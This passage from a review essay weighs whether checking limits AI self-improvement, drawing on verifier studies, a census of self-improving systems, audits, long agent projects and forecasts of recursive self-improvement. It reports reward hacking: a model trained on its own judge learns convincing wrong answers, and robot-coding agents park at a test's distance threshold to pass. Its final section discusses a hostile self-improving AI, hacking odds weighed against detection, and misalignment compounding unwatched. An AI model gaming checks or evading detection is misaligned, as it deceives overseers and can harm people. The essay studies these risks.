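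Mahmoud's team also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with a rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned to meet the criteria unprompted. This measure reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training, but the researchers needed the panel to find out that it worked.

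### Attempts too poor to check

Some tasks may look impossible to check only because the attempts are so bad. To test this idea, one researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei on debate as a method of AI safety. In the experiment, a small neural network tries to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both use a search program to plan their moves.

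The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each model met in three attempts. Judged only as right or wrong, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when most succeeded, and all three attempts by GPT-5.6 were right. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders, while o1 built a working search and debate in one attempt. GPT-4.1 and o3 got most of the experiment right but made subtle errors, such as leaving out a minus sign, which turned the two opponents into partners.

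The researcher argues that this task would have seemed unsuitable for automatic scoring in 2023, because every attempt was too far from correct for a check to separate better attempts from worse ones. The formula for the gap supports this argument, since if all the attempts are equally bad, the difference in quality is zero and even a perfect judge adds nothing. Once models produced partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements became a useful check.

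This example is a reason to be careful about assuming that today's uncheckable tasks will stay uncheckable. But it is only one task, and a person wrote the requirements using a published paper that showed what a correct result looked like. Better attempts made that check useful, but they did not supply the knowledge in it. In law or history, experts might still disagree about which of two excellent answers is better.

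### Whether checking can be bootstrapped

None of these projects has demonstrated a fully bootstrapped verifier, one that keeps improving using only its own verdicts. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) identify the main obstacle as the lack of a training signal for catching one's own errors. They find that when a model repeatedly checks and revises its work, the verifier's scores can rise while accuracy stays the same. Training a verifier specifically for this checking helped a great deal. When they used its feedback to train the model that writes the answers, that model's success rate on a single attempt rose 30% above the level where standard training had stopped improving it.

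An agent that has evidence to consult can do some checking without being told which answers are right. With both models, VeriHarness without any checking skills still scored about 4 points higher than a single attempt, using only the task files, the differences between attempts, and a procedure designed by people. The graders' verdicts became important when the model had to find errors that it consistently overlooked.

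Using an outside signal to develop checks, rather than to judge every task, can still save a lot of work. Graders scored VeriHarness's development tasks, and the skills learned from them then helped on held-out tasks. How far this reduces the need for human judgement depends on how well a check carries over to new kinds of work. VeriHarness's held-out tasks came from the same benchmarks as its development tasks. Goel and colleagues found that training on research plans in one field also improved plans in others, but they measured the improvement using published papers and rubrics that already existed in those fields. An agent entering a field without such material would have no comparable way to test whether its checks still worked.

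## Surveys of where self-improvement loops have been built

If checking limits self-extension, most successful systems across the field should be in areas where checking is easy. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed more generally that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check.

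Wei considers a task easy to check if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Under these conditions, a neural network can take many training steps and learn a lot from each.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past ten years, and nearly all of those benchmarks met the first four conditions. But Wei also says a benchmark that didn't meet these conditions would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so they can't show how much worse AI does on such tasks.

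The law is about training a model's weights, which takes a huge number of verdicts. An agent deciding whether to store one script may need only a few, so the law applies to skill libraries only by analogy. It also doesn't imply a fixed limit, because people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests in advance, as Wei points out.

### A census of 55 loops

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the MetaRSI paper mentioned earlier, lists 45 self-improving systems published between 2022 and August 2026. To be included, a system had to use records of its own runs to propose a change, apply the change to its own data, harness or weights, start the next round from the changed version, and report a result on a named benchmark. Some systems worked in more than one field, so the paper counts 55 loops across 22 fields.

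Tan and colleagues placed each field on one of five rungs, based on how a benchmark of its practical work determines success. The last column shows the average of the best published model scores, which exist for 17 of the fields.

| Rung | How the benchmark determines success | Fields | Loops | Average model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executable tests or exact answers | 9 | 41 | 91.6% |
| 2 | Simulation or numerical calculation | 2 | 10 | 55.0% |
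| 3 | Reproduction of a reported result | 2 | 2 | 58.6% |
| 4 | Physical work with an instrument | 3 | 1 | 32.6% |
| 5 | Expert judgement with no agreed right answer | 6 | 1 | 72.2% |

Rungs 1 to 3 hold 53 of the 55 loops, and rung 1 alone holds 41. The rank correlation between a field's rung and its number of loops is −0.75, where −1 would mean that fields higher up the ladder always had fewer loops. An earlier version of the census listed 22 loops. None of the 33 added since is on rung 4 or 5, and the eight fields that had no loops in that version still have none.

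The two exceptions are weaker than they look. The loop in law comes from a system that matched cases to criminal charges, a task Tan and colleagues describe as rung-1 work inside a rung-5 field. The loop in robotics is probably Hyperagents, the only listed system with a robotics test. In that test, it had to design reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training.

A system can also use a weaker check than its rung suggests, because the rung describes the field and not the loop. MOSS improved itself on software tasks using a rubric with no answer key, although software engineering is on rung 1. Sorted by check rather than by field, 31 of the 45 systems relied on tests or answer keys and 10 on scores from games or simulators. Tan and colleagues classify the other four as relying on a model judge, a rubric or expert review.

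### Whether ability explains the pattern

Researchers might build loops wherever models are already good, regardless of how the results are checked. In the 17 fields with a model score, the correlation between that score and the number of loops is +0.64. Models also tend to do best on rung 1, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on checking.

Tan and colleagues used partial correlations to separate the roles of rung and model score. This method predicts two quantities from a third with straight-line fits, then measures how closely the prediction errors correlate. Among fields with similar model scores, those on higher rungs had fewer loops (−0.67, p = 0.005). Among fields on similar rungs, those with higher scores had more loops, but the evidence was weaker (+0.45, p = 0.08). Tan and colleagues conclude that "verification, not capability, sets the frontier".

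The data don't support a conclusion that firm. With only 17 fields, a correlation of +0.45 could reflect a real and fairly large effect of ability. The model scores are also hard to compare. The scores for history, philosophy, economics and health come from GPT-4o, an old model, answering multiple-choice questions, while most rung-1 scores come from 2026 models. Tan and colleagues treat the scores as upper limits, because models score 35 to 83 points lower on benchmarks of practical work in the six fields where they compared the two.

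The result favoring checkability over ability depends heavily on how well GPT-4o's exam scores represent its ability in a field such as history. If the true score for all five scored fields on rung 5 were 50% instead of about 72%, the partial correlation for the rung, recalculated from the census's table, would shrink from −0.67 to −0.36, while the one for ability would stay at about +0.46.

Assigning fields to rungs also requires judgement. Tan and colleagues put materials science on rung 4 because its practical work is making materials, although a computer can calculate whether some proposed materials would be stable. The correlation mostly reflects a difference between rung 1 and the other rungs. Of the 17 fields, none outside rung 1 has more than one loop, so the data are weak evidence on whether rung 3 is better than rung 5.

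The biggest problem with the census is that it counts only loops that people built and measured. It leaves out failed attempts and systems without a named benchmark. Researchers work where benchmarks exist, and benchmarks exist mostly where scoring is easy. The census has no loops in the study of history, which could mean that self-improvement fails there or that nobody has tried it. It has none in engineering design either, even though simulators can check much of the work. An automatic test also doesn't guarantee a gain. Skill∞ had an automatic test in every field, but in cybersecurity and finance it did no better than an agent without skills.

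### How well studies support their claims

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines what studies of self-improving systems measured. It covers 173 preprints, posted by mid-October 2026, with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of these, 114 ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of those 114 described their systems as recursive self-improvement.

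Of the 90 studies, 65 (72%) were in fields with verifiable results. The other 25 included open-ended work that people or models had to grade. The census was more lopsided, with only two of 55 loops on rungs 4 and 5. Tan's team classified work differently, but 64 of the 90 studies also appeared after the census ended, so researchers may be moving into fields that are harder to check.

The evaluations in those fields were weaker. Of the 25 studies, one used only human raters, four used only a model judge, 15 mixed several kinds of grader, and five reported no evaluation beyond the tasks used in development. One system in the audit, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improved a proof-writing model together with the model that graded it. The proof-writing model beat a human-designed baseline only when the scoring panel included its own grader. Without that grader, it scored 4.03 and the baseline scored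 4.08.

Across all 90 studies, 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in choosing what to keep. Chen and colleagues show why this matters by imagining a loop that never improves. The agent scores its original version and 99 proposed changes, none of them any better, and the scores differ only by chance. It accepts a change whenever the score is the highest so far. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the expected number of accepted changes is

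1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the agent will report an average gain of 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. On a fresh set of tasks, the average gain would be zero.

Only 22% of the studies ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated each result. The rest can't show whether their gains would happen again, though those gains may still be real. Rerunning a loop can be expensive if each run trains a model.

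Both percentages are probably too high. A language model proposed most of the classifications, and a person then independently classified a random sample. The two sets of classifications differed in 177 cases, and a third reader agreed with the person in 174 of them. Among the 22 self-described recursive systems in that sample, 45% reported results on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% evaluated repeated runs.

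Evidence that systems get better at improving themselves is even scarcer. Of 26 studies that claimed this, only four ran an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure from the same starting point with the same budget. In one of the four, by Tan and colleagues, the original procedure added 4.9 points to a system, and the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy.

In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own results show that gains in development carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate evaluation. This happened even with executable tests. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent, rose 42.4 points, from 50.8% to 93.2%, on the 60 tasks it practised on, but its gains on two held-out benchmarks were smaller, though still substantial, at 10.0 and 13.3 points.

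### A judge that accepted more wrong answers

Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with two cases. One, from outside their sample, is an experiment in Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K word problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

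The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. Zhou tested them on a panel of judges from three model families, counting an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. After training, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. When Zhou trained the model on correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy didn't widen.

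Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers, so a weak model leaves the most room for this failure. When the model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 points. With a Gemma model, the failure appeared in only three of five runs.

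Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to about 1%, compared with 72% when it was told to recheck the calculation. The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, which this one could do 93% of the time. On programming tasks, a smaller judge did slightly worse with the method than without it because most of its own solutions were wrong.

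Zhou also trained the model using verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. With this reliable check, the model no longer learned to produce convincing errors and the false acceptances disappeared, but its accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

### Robot skills that passed their tests

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes the other case. A robot in a simulated kitchen had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. Coding agents wrote its skills and installed other models for it to use, and each change had to pass tests in the simulator. After 123 rounds over several weeks, many changes had passed, but the robot had never completed the task.

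The agents could solve some problems on their own. For example, the condiments started out of view, and at first the robot confidently chose similar-looking objects. After the evaluator reported that no camera could see the target, an agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a fault in it and built a working search skill.

Elsewhere, the tests rewarded the wrong thing. One test counted a target as reachable if it lay within a certain distance of the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot at almost exactly that distance, where the arm couldn't grasp the object. Some tests replayed only failures the agent had already seen, and about two dozen changes passed on that basis alone.

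The robot's vision models could find shelves but not tell which was on top, so the agent wrote geometric rules to identify "the top shelf." The skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds and still failed when the viewpoint changed. A vision-language model identified the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried, but the agents turned to this kind of model only after a person suggested it. Even then, the robot's skills never called the new models.

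The length of the task made improvements hard to notice. If everything else stays the same, the effect of improving one step is

change in task success = chance of reaching the step × improvement in the step × chance of finishing afterwards.

Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 10% of attempts and finishes 20% of the time after a successful grasp. Raising the grasp's success rate from 40% to 80% would raise overall success by only 0.8 percentage points, and nine in ten attempts wouldn't test the new grasp. Almost all the accepted changes therefore concerned perception, the first step, where the agents had the most failures to learn from.

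The final task was easy to check because the simulator could immediately detect whether the condiments were on the shelf. But every attempt failed, so this check couldn't rank them, which Wei's fifth condition requires. Progress depended on good checks for the intermediate steps, which people had to keep repairing. They made 113 repairs to the testing system and the information it gave the agents, about two for every accepted skill change.

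This was one long run without a control, so Wang can't say how much each fault contributed. The run also doesn't show that self-improvement can't work in robotics. Wang cites ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents reached near-perfect success on dexterous tasks with real robots. Its designers had built automatic ways to reset the equipment and check each result.

### Rankings of checking signals

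Two surveys from 2026 rank kinds of check across many fields. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the survey of 1,250 papers whose ranking appeared earlier, adds that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement "tracks this hierarchy". Chen and colleagues describe the hierarchy as qualitative. One person classified the survey's papers by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts. The classification records what each system improves, not how much it improved under each kind of check. The claim is therefore an interpretation of the literature, though experiments on individual systems make it plausible.

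Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, read the full reports on 24 "AI scientists", systems that carry out research and often write papers about it. They recorded what an outside reviewer could inspect. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems could run their research loop without a person. Seven of these were checked only by running the procedure again, one had only its creators' word that the results were sound, and one, which predates language-model agents, checked its results against something outside the system.

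Those are observations, although the coders agreed less often about autonomy than about what a system had released. The survey goes further and argues that discoveries are trustworthy because a verifier decides what counts. Its best examples include FunSearch, which found new mathematical results by running programs that a language model had written. But a survey of results that outsiders can confirm will draw mostly on fields where confirming is easy, because good work in other fields would be harder to recognise.

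Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers, with formal proof at the top, executable tests and physical experiments just below it, and human judgement and model opinion in the bottom three. Tan and colleagues put physical experiments on rung 4 of 5. The rankings differ because Ding's team ordered checks by how much people can trust them, while rungs 1 to 4 of Tan's ladder are ordered broadly by cost. A laboratory experiment can be reliable but too slow for training that needs millions of verdicts. An agent that adds a few skills a month, and will use each one for years, could wait for the result.

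## Reports from long autonomous projects, and the forecasts drawn from them

The surveys cover loops that researchers built for measurement. A few practitioners have instead given agents one large job, left them to work for days or weeks, and judged the result, as Wang did with the kitchen robot. Their reports have no control groups, and often the only judge is the person who ran the project. They show how far agents can get when checking takes little effort, and forecasters use them to predict whether AI will soon improve itself without human help.

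### Months of software work

In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described several such trials in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is short for software engineering). Two were software projects that would take an estimated 3 to 30 person-years. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to aim for and how to measure it, then left the agents to work with few interruptions.

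The agents wrote tests, ran their program against them and fixed whatever failed. Because they could keep repeating this, a bad decision seldom did lasting damage. Several agents can also write separate test suites, which reduces the risk that one misreading spoils all the tests.

Greenblatt judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. One program came close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The code was low quality. The agents also tended to stop too early, and Greenblatt had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to keep going.

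These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which models made short programs worse by revising them against their own tests. Greenblatt's models were much newer, but the kind of task probably mattered too. Agents were especially good at replacing an existing program with one that does the same job. For these tasks, unlike when building something new, an agent can run the old program to get the expected outputs for its tests. The earlier models often got those outputs wrong when they wrote their own tests.

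Agents made far less progress on an AI research task in which they had to improve something that people had already optimised well. They achieved what a strong professional might in a few days to just over a week. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt did not disclose the tasks, so nobody else can check the estimates, and estimating how many months of human work an unfinished program represents involves a lot of guessing. Public projects make the estimates more believable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, lists a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a very large game, all of which would have taken people weeks or months.

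### What the agent can check and what only its trainers can

METR gives agents tasks that people have also done and calculates a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Greenblatt estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's task suite. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four, and one well over 100 is plausible.

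The horizon for 90% success is much shorter, perhaps hours or days. This matters for self-extension because, as in the skill library, a new program that needs three earlier ones works only if all three work. But Greenblatt notes that most failures occur because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. An agent that can tell from its tests which projects failed can avoid building on them.

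METR's own tasks are well defined and easy to verify, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, so the factor of 20 is not a comparison between tasks with and without a check. Greenblatt's three classes of task help explain how the horizons can still differ so much.

| Class of task | Who can check the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to check | The agent while it works, and its developer during training | Writing a faster replacement for an existing program |
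| Checkable for training but not by the agent | The developer, who holds the answers or tests | Solving a problem with a hidden answer key |
| Harder to check | Nobody, at least not quickly | Choosing a new direction for research |

Greenblatt thinks agents' performance drops much more between the first class and the second than between the second and the third. In the first class, the developer can train the model with a check that is easy to run, and the agent can use the same check to catch mistakes while working. In the second class, only the developer benefits from such a check.

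An agent choosing which skills to keep needs a check it can run itself. Researchers may learn from hidden tests that a skill is bad, but the agent doesn't unless someone gives it the verdict, as CoEvoSkills did. Agents could therefore still struggle to extend themselves in some fields that the surveys count as easy to check.

Greenblatt attributes the factor of 20 partly to checking, but also to two other causes: such software can improve in small steps, and METR's remaining unsolved tasks are less typical of software work. No trial isolated the effect of checking by keeping the task the same and changing only who could check it.

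### Whether these projects extended the agents

An agent can finish a very large task without becoming more capable. The best-known long projects differ in how much they produced that the agents could use afterward.

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. People give it a starting program and a way to score new versions automatically. Language models propose edits, a second program runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps good versions for the models to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 algorithm needs. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, so this gain slightly helps the system that produced it.

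The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was a larger job with less feedback of this kind. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

AI has also proved major theorems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

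| Project | What checked the work | Lasting self-extension |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's software projects | Tests written by the agents | None reported; the code and tests served one project |
| AlphaEvolve | Scoring programs written by people | A little, through faster training of the models it uses |
| Bun rewrite | The compiler, tests and a supervising engineer | None; the result is a program for other people |
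| Proofs of VP ≠ VNP | Lean | None, though later proofs can build on the theorem |

Work inside AI companies comes closer. *When AI builds itself*, from the Anthropic Institute, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. When that code helps train or test the next Claude, it lasts beyond the task it was written for and can benefit a later model. But people still choose the goals and review much of the work, so the company is improving its models with AI's help. Recursive self-improvement would go further, with AI systems designing successors that are even better at designing successors.

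### The forecasts of November 2026

The most dramatic recent forecasts rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

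Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. The term means roughly that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

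Lifland and colleagues calculate that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027 even if the recent pace merely continues in a straight line. Further automation would bring the date forward. Among their simulated futures that match METR's estimate of AI's current contribution, the median date is February 2027. A separate extrapolation, from employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly reads METR's report as suggesting that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

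The starting figure is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times faster. A doubling of the overall pace gives about that figure if AI's 80% share is measured on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. But Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. By the same calculation, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would mean that AI alone makes progress only 1.3 times faster.

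Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The February 2027 date also comes from a model in which the present acceleration recently had less than a 4% chance, even with the most aggressive settings. Filtering the model's simulated futures to fit the new estimate doesn't show that the model correctly represents the cause of the acceleration.

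METR's headline estimate is for well-defined tasks. The forecasts that extend it to a superhuman researcher depend on the assumption that progress on such tasks will speed up the rest of AI research.

### How much AI research is cheap to check

In *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, the economist Christian Catalini argues that AI is making new ideas almost free, so the cost of identifying the correct ones now sets the pace of progress. If one unusual combination of ideas in a thousand is worth $1 million and the rest are worth nothing, an unchecked one is worth $1,000 on average, however many the AI produces. Later work can build safely only on ideas that somebody has confirmed.

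Catalini's main example is a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved it with methods from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Mathematicians could use the result because they could check the proof, whereas a bold proposal for a company's strategy might take years to test.

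Catalini describes AI research as "instantly benchmarked, self-grading" and puts it among the fields where AI will advance fastest. Greenblatt disagrees after trying to automate parts of it. Some work is easy to check, such as implementing a precisely specified design, building well-specified internal tools, or comparing prompts on a good benchmark. But most research needs expensive experiments, or judgement about what to try and what the results mean. Even a change that speeds up a full-scale training run is expensive to check, because somebody has to run enough of it to see whether the model got worse.

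Greenblatt's account fits better with what developers of large models describe. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, estimates in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. Improving one score is fairly easy, but it is much harder to do so without making the model worse elsewhere, and no single benchmark measures that damage.

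Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows why the share matters. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

If 80% of the work becomes ten times faster, research overall goes 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times faster. Anthropic has already seen this effect, as Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer helps, but in a retrospective test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

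Lambert expects such frictions to keep progress roughly linear. A researcher may gain a lot from directing three or four agents and something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of useful tasks for 300 every day. Agents based on similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. And when an experiment needs a large share of a company's computers, its leaders have to decide whose idea to test. AI would still improve AI, but some of the gain would be lost in each round.

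Anthropic replies that most progress has never depended on rare insights. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. On a standard test, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The size of the figure depends on how slow the starting code is, so it doesn't mean that real training became 52 times faster.)

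Greenblatt partly shares this view and believes that very fast engineers with only moderate judgement could speed up research a great deal. Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up the present way of working, but researchers can change how they work. If small experiments took almost no effort, they would reorganise their work to rely on them, and easy tasks would make up a larger share of it. For the acceleration to keep compounding, though, each generation of AI has to take over more of the remaining work, including the choices that are hard to check.

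### Whether the skill carries over

There is some evidence that models are getting better at such choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. But Anthropic had selected moments when the human could have chosen better. On 127 others, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

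An open-ended project in AI safety gave a similarly mixed result. Claude agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products, so the score only partly measured what the company needed.

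METR has since tested judgement more directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These were public models, and companies have stronger private ones, so the result doesn't refute a forecast based on Anthropic's internal data. It is still some evidence against the AI Futures Project's filtered model, whose typical future has AI matching a median researcher's judgement by September 2026.

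Tom Reed takes the doubts about transfer furthest in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He starts from the premise that AI systems get good at what they have practised. He argues that AI companies lack the data to practise most kinds of work, because written records usually describe a task without recording how somebody did it. Code is an exception, since the text is the work itself. Better learning algorithms can't learn from records that don't exist. He concludes that automated researchers in a datacentre would improve their systems' benchmark scores and mistake that for general ability. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

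Reed cites as evidence METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, but this supports only the narrower claim that benchmark scores can overstate usefulness.

Anthropic, by contrast, expects that systems able to do AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science, but the essay reports no test of this. Mathematics gives some support, since the OpenAI model solved a geometry problem with tools from another branch, but both branches share the same standard of proof.

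### Whether deployment supplies the missing feedback

Reed concludes that AI can become good at most work only by doing it for real customers, whose behaviour shows whether the result was useful. Simulations can't replace them, because people in a market often form their preferences only when they face an actual choice. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that the systems that most exceeded human ability, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that contained everything relevant to the task. Most workplaces are far more complex and give much weaker signals of success.

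Reed accepts that AI researchers might invent an algorithm that learns new work very quickly, but doubts they could recognise a good one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. A company could partly meet this need by holding back whole fields for which it has good data, then measuring how fast each algorithm learns them. That would test learning on unfamiliar problems, but only on kinds that people have already recorded.

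Catalini sees more hope in simulation. If models of the physical and social world became realistic enough, a computer could carry out checks that now take years. This is easier to imagine for robots than for markets, because physical laws don't depend on what customers want. Catalini also expects people to build new measurements for fields that lack them, so that AI could advance quickly in those fields too.

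Deployment is also a limited check, because customers may never notice a small error and some results take years to appear. Anthropic accepts that greater intelligence can't reveal the effects of using a drug for decades before those decades have passed. More copies of the agent would collect more feedback at once, but slow results would take just as long to appear.

If Reed is right, agents would extend their own capabilities outside software at the pace of ordinary business, and companies that hold records of real work would have a good deal of power over that process. Progress would be slower than in the forecasts of November 2026, but it would not stop permanently. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and expects the world to look very different within 50 years.

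### Danger from unreliable skills

Reed optimistically forecasts that if a hostile AI improved itself in isolation, its plans would fail in the real world, much as a board-game strategy does when the other players start moving. This is plausible for plans that need many things to go right. A ten-step plan whose steps each work half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

Other kinds of harm need only one success. A method of breaking into computers that works 1% of the time would ordinarily be a poor skill to keep, but used on 100 independent targets it has a 63% chance of working at least once. The consequences of failure limit the attacker. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that defenders notice and stop the attack for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%. So a limit on reliable self-extension protects people mainly where failures have serious consequences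 for the attacker or are easy to detect.

Hacking is also easy to check because a break-in either works or doesn't, so the limit gives little protection there. Greenblatt found that agents were quite good at hacking when they used a moderately sophisticated harness. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that defenders now struggle to repair them fast enough. An AI that remained poor at law, history and business strategy could still do great damage by hacking.

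In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The AI Futures Project is worried about the models' successors, which METR's low-risk judgement does not cover.

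A shortage of good checks could make those successors more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and want an industry-wide pause. Anthropic considers it possible that today's rare misaligned behaviour would compound as models built their successors, and that people would fail to build the tools needed to notice. A developer can quickly measure whether a new model writes faster code, but it is much harder to find out whether the model will behave well when it has real power and nobody is watching. A shortage of checks could therefore hold back safety work more than capability work.
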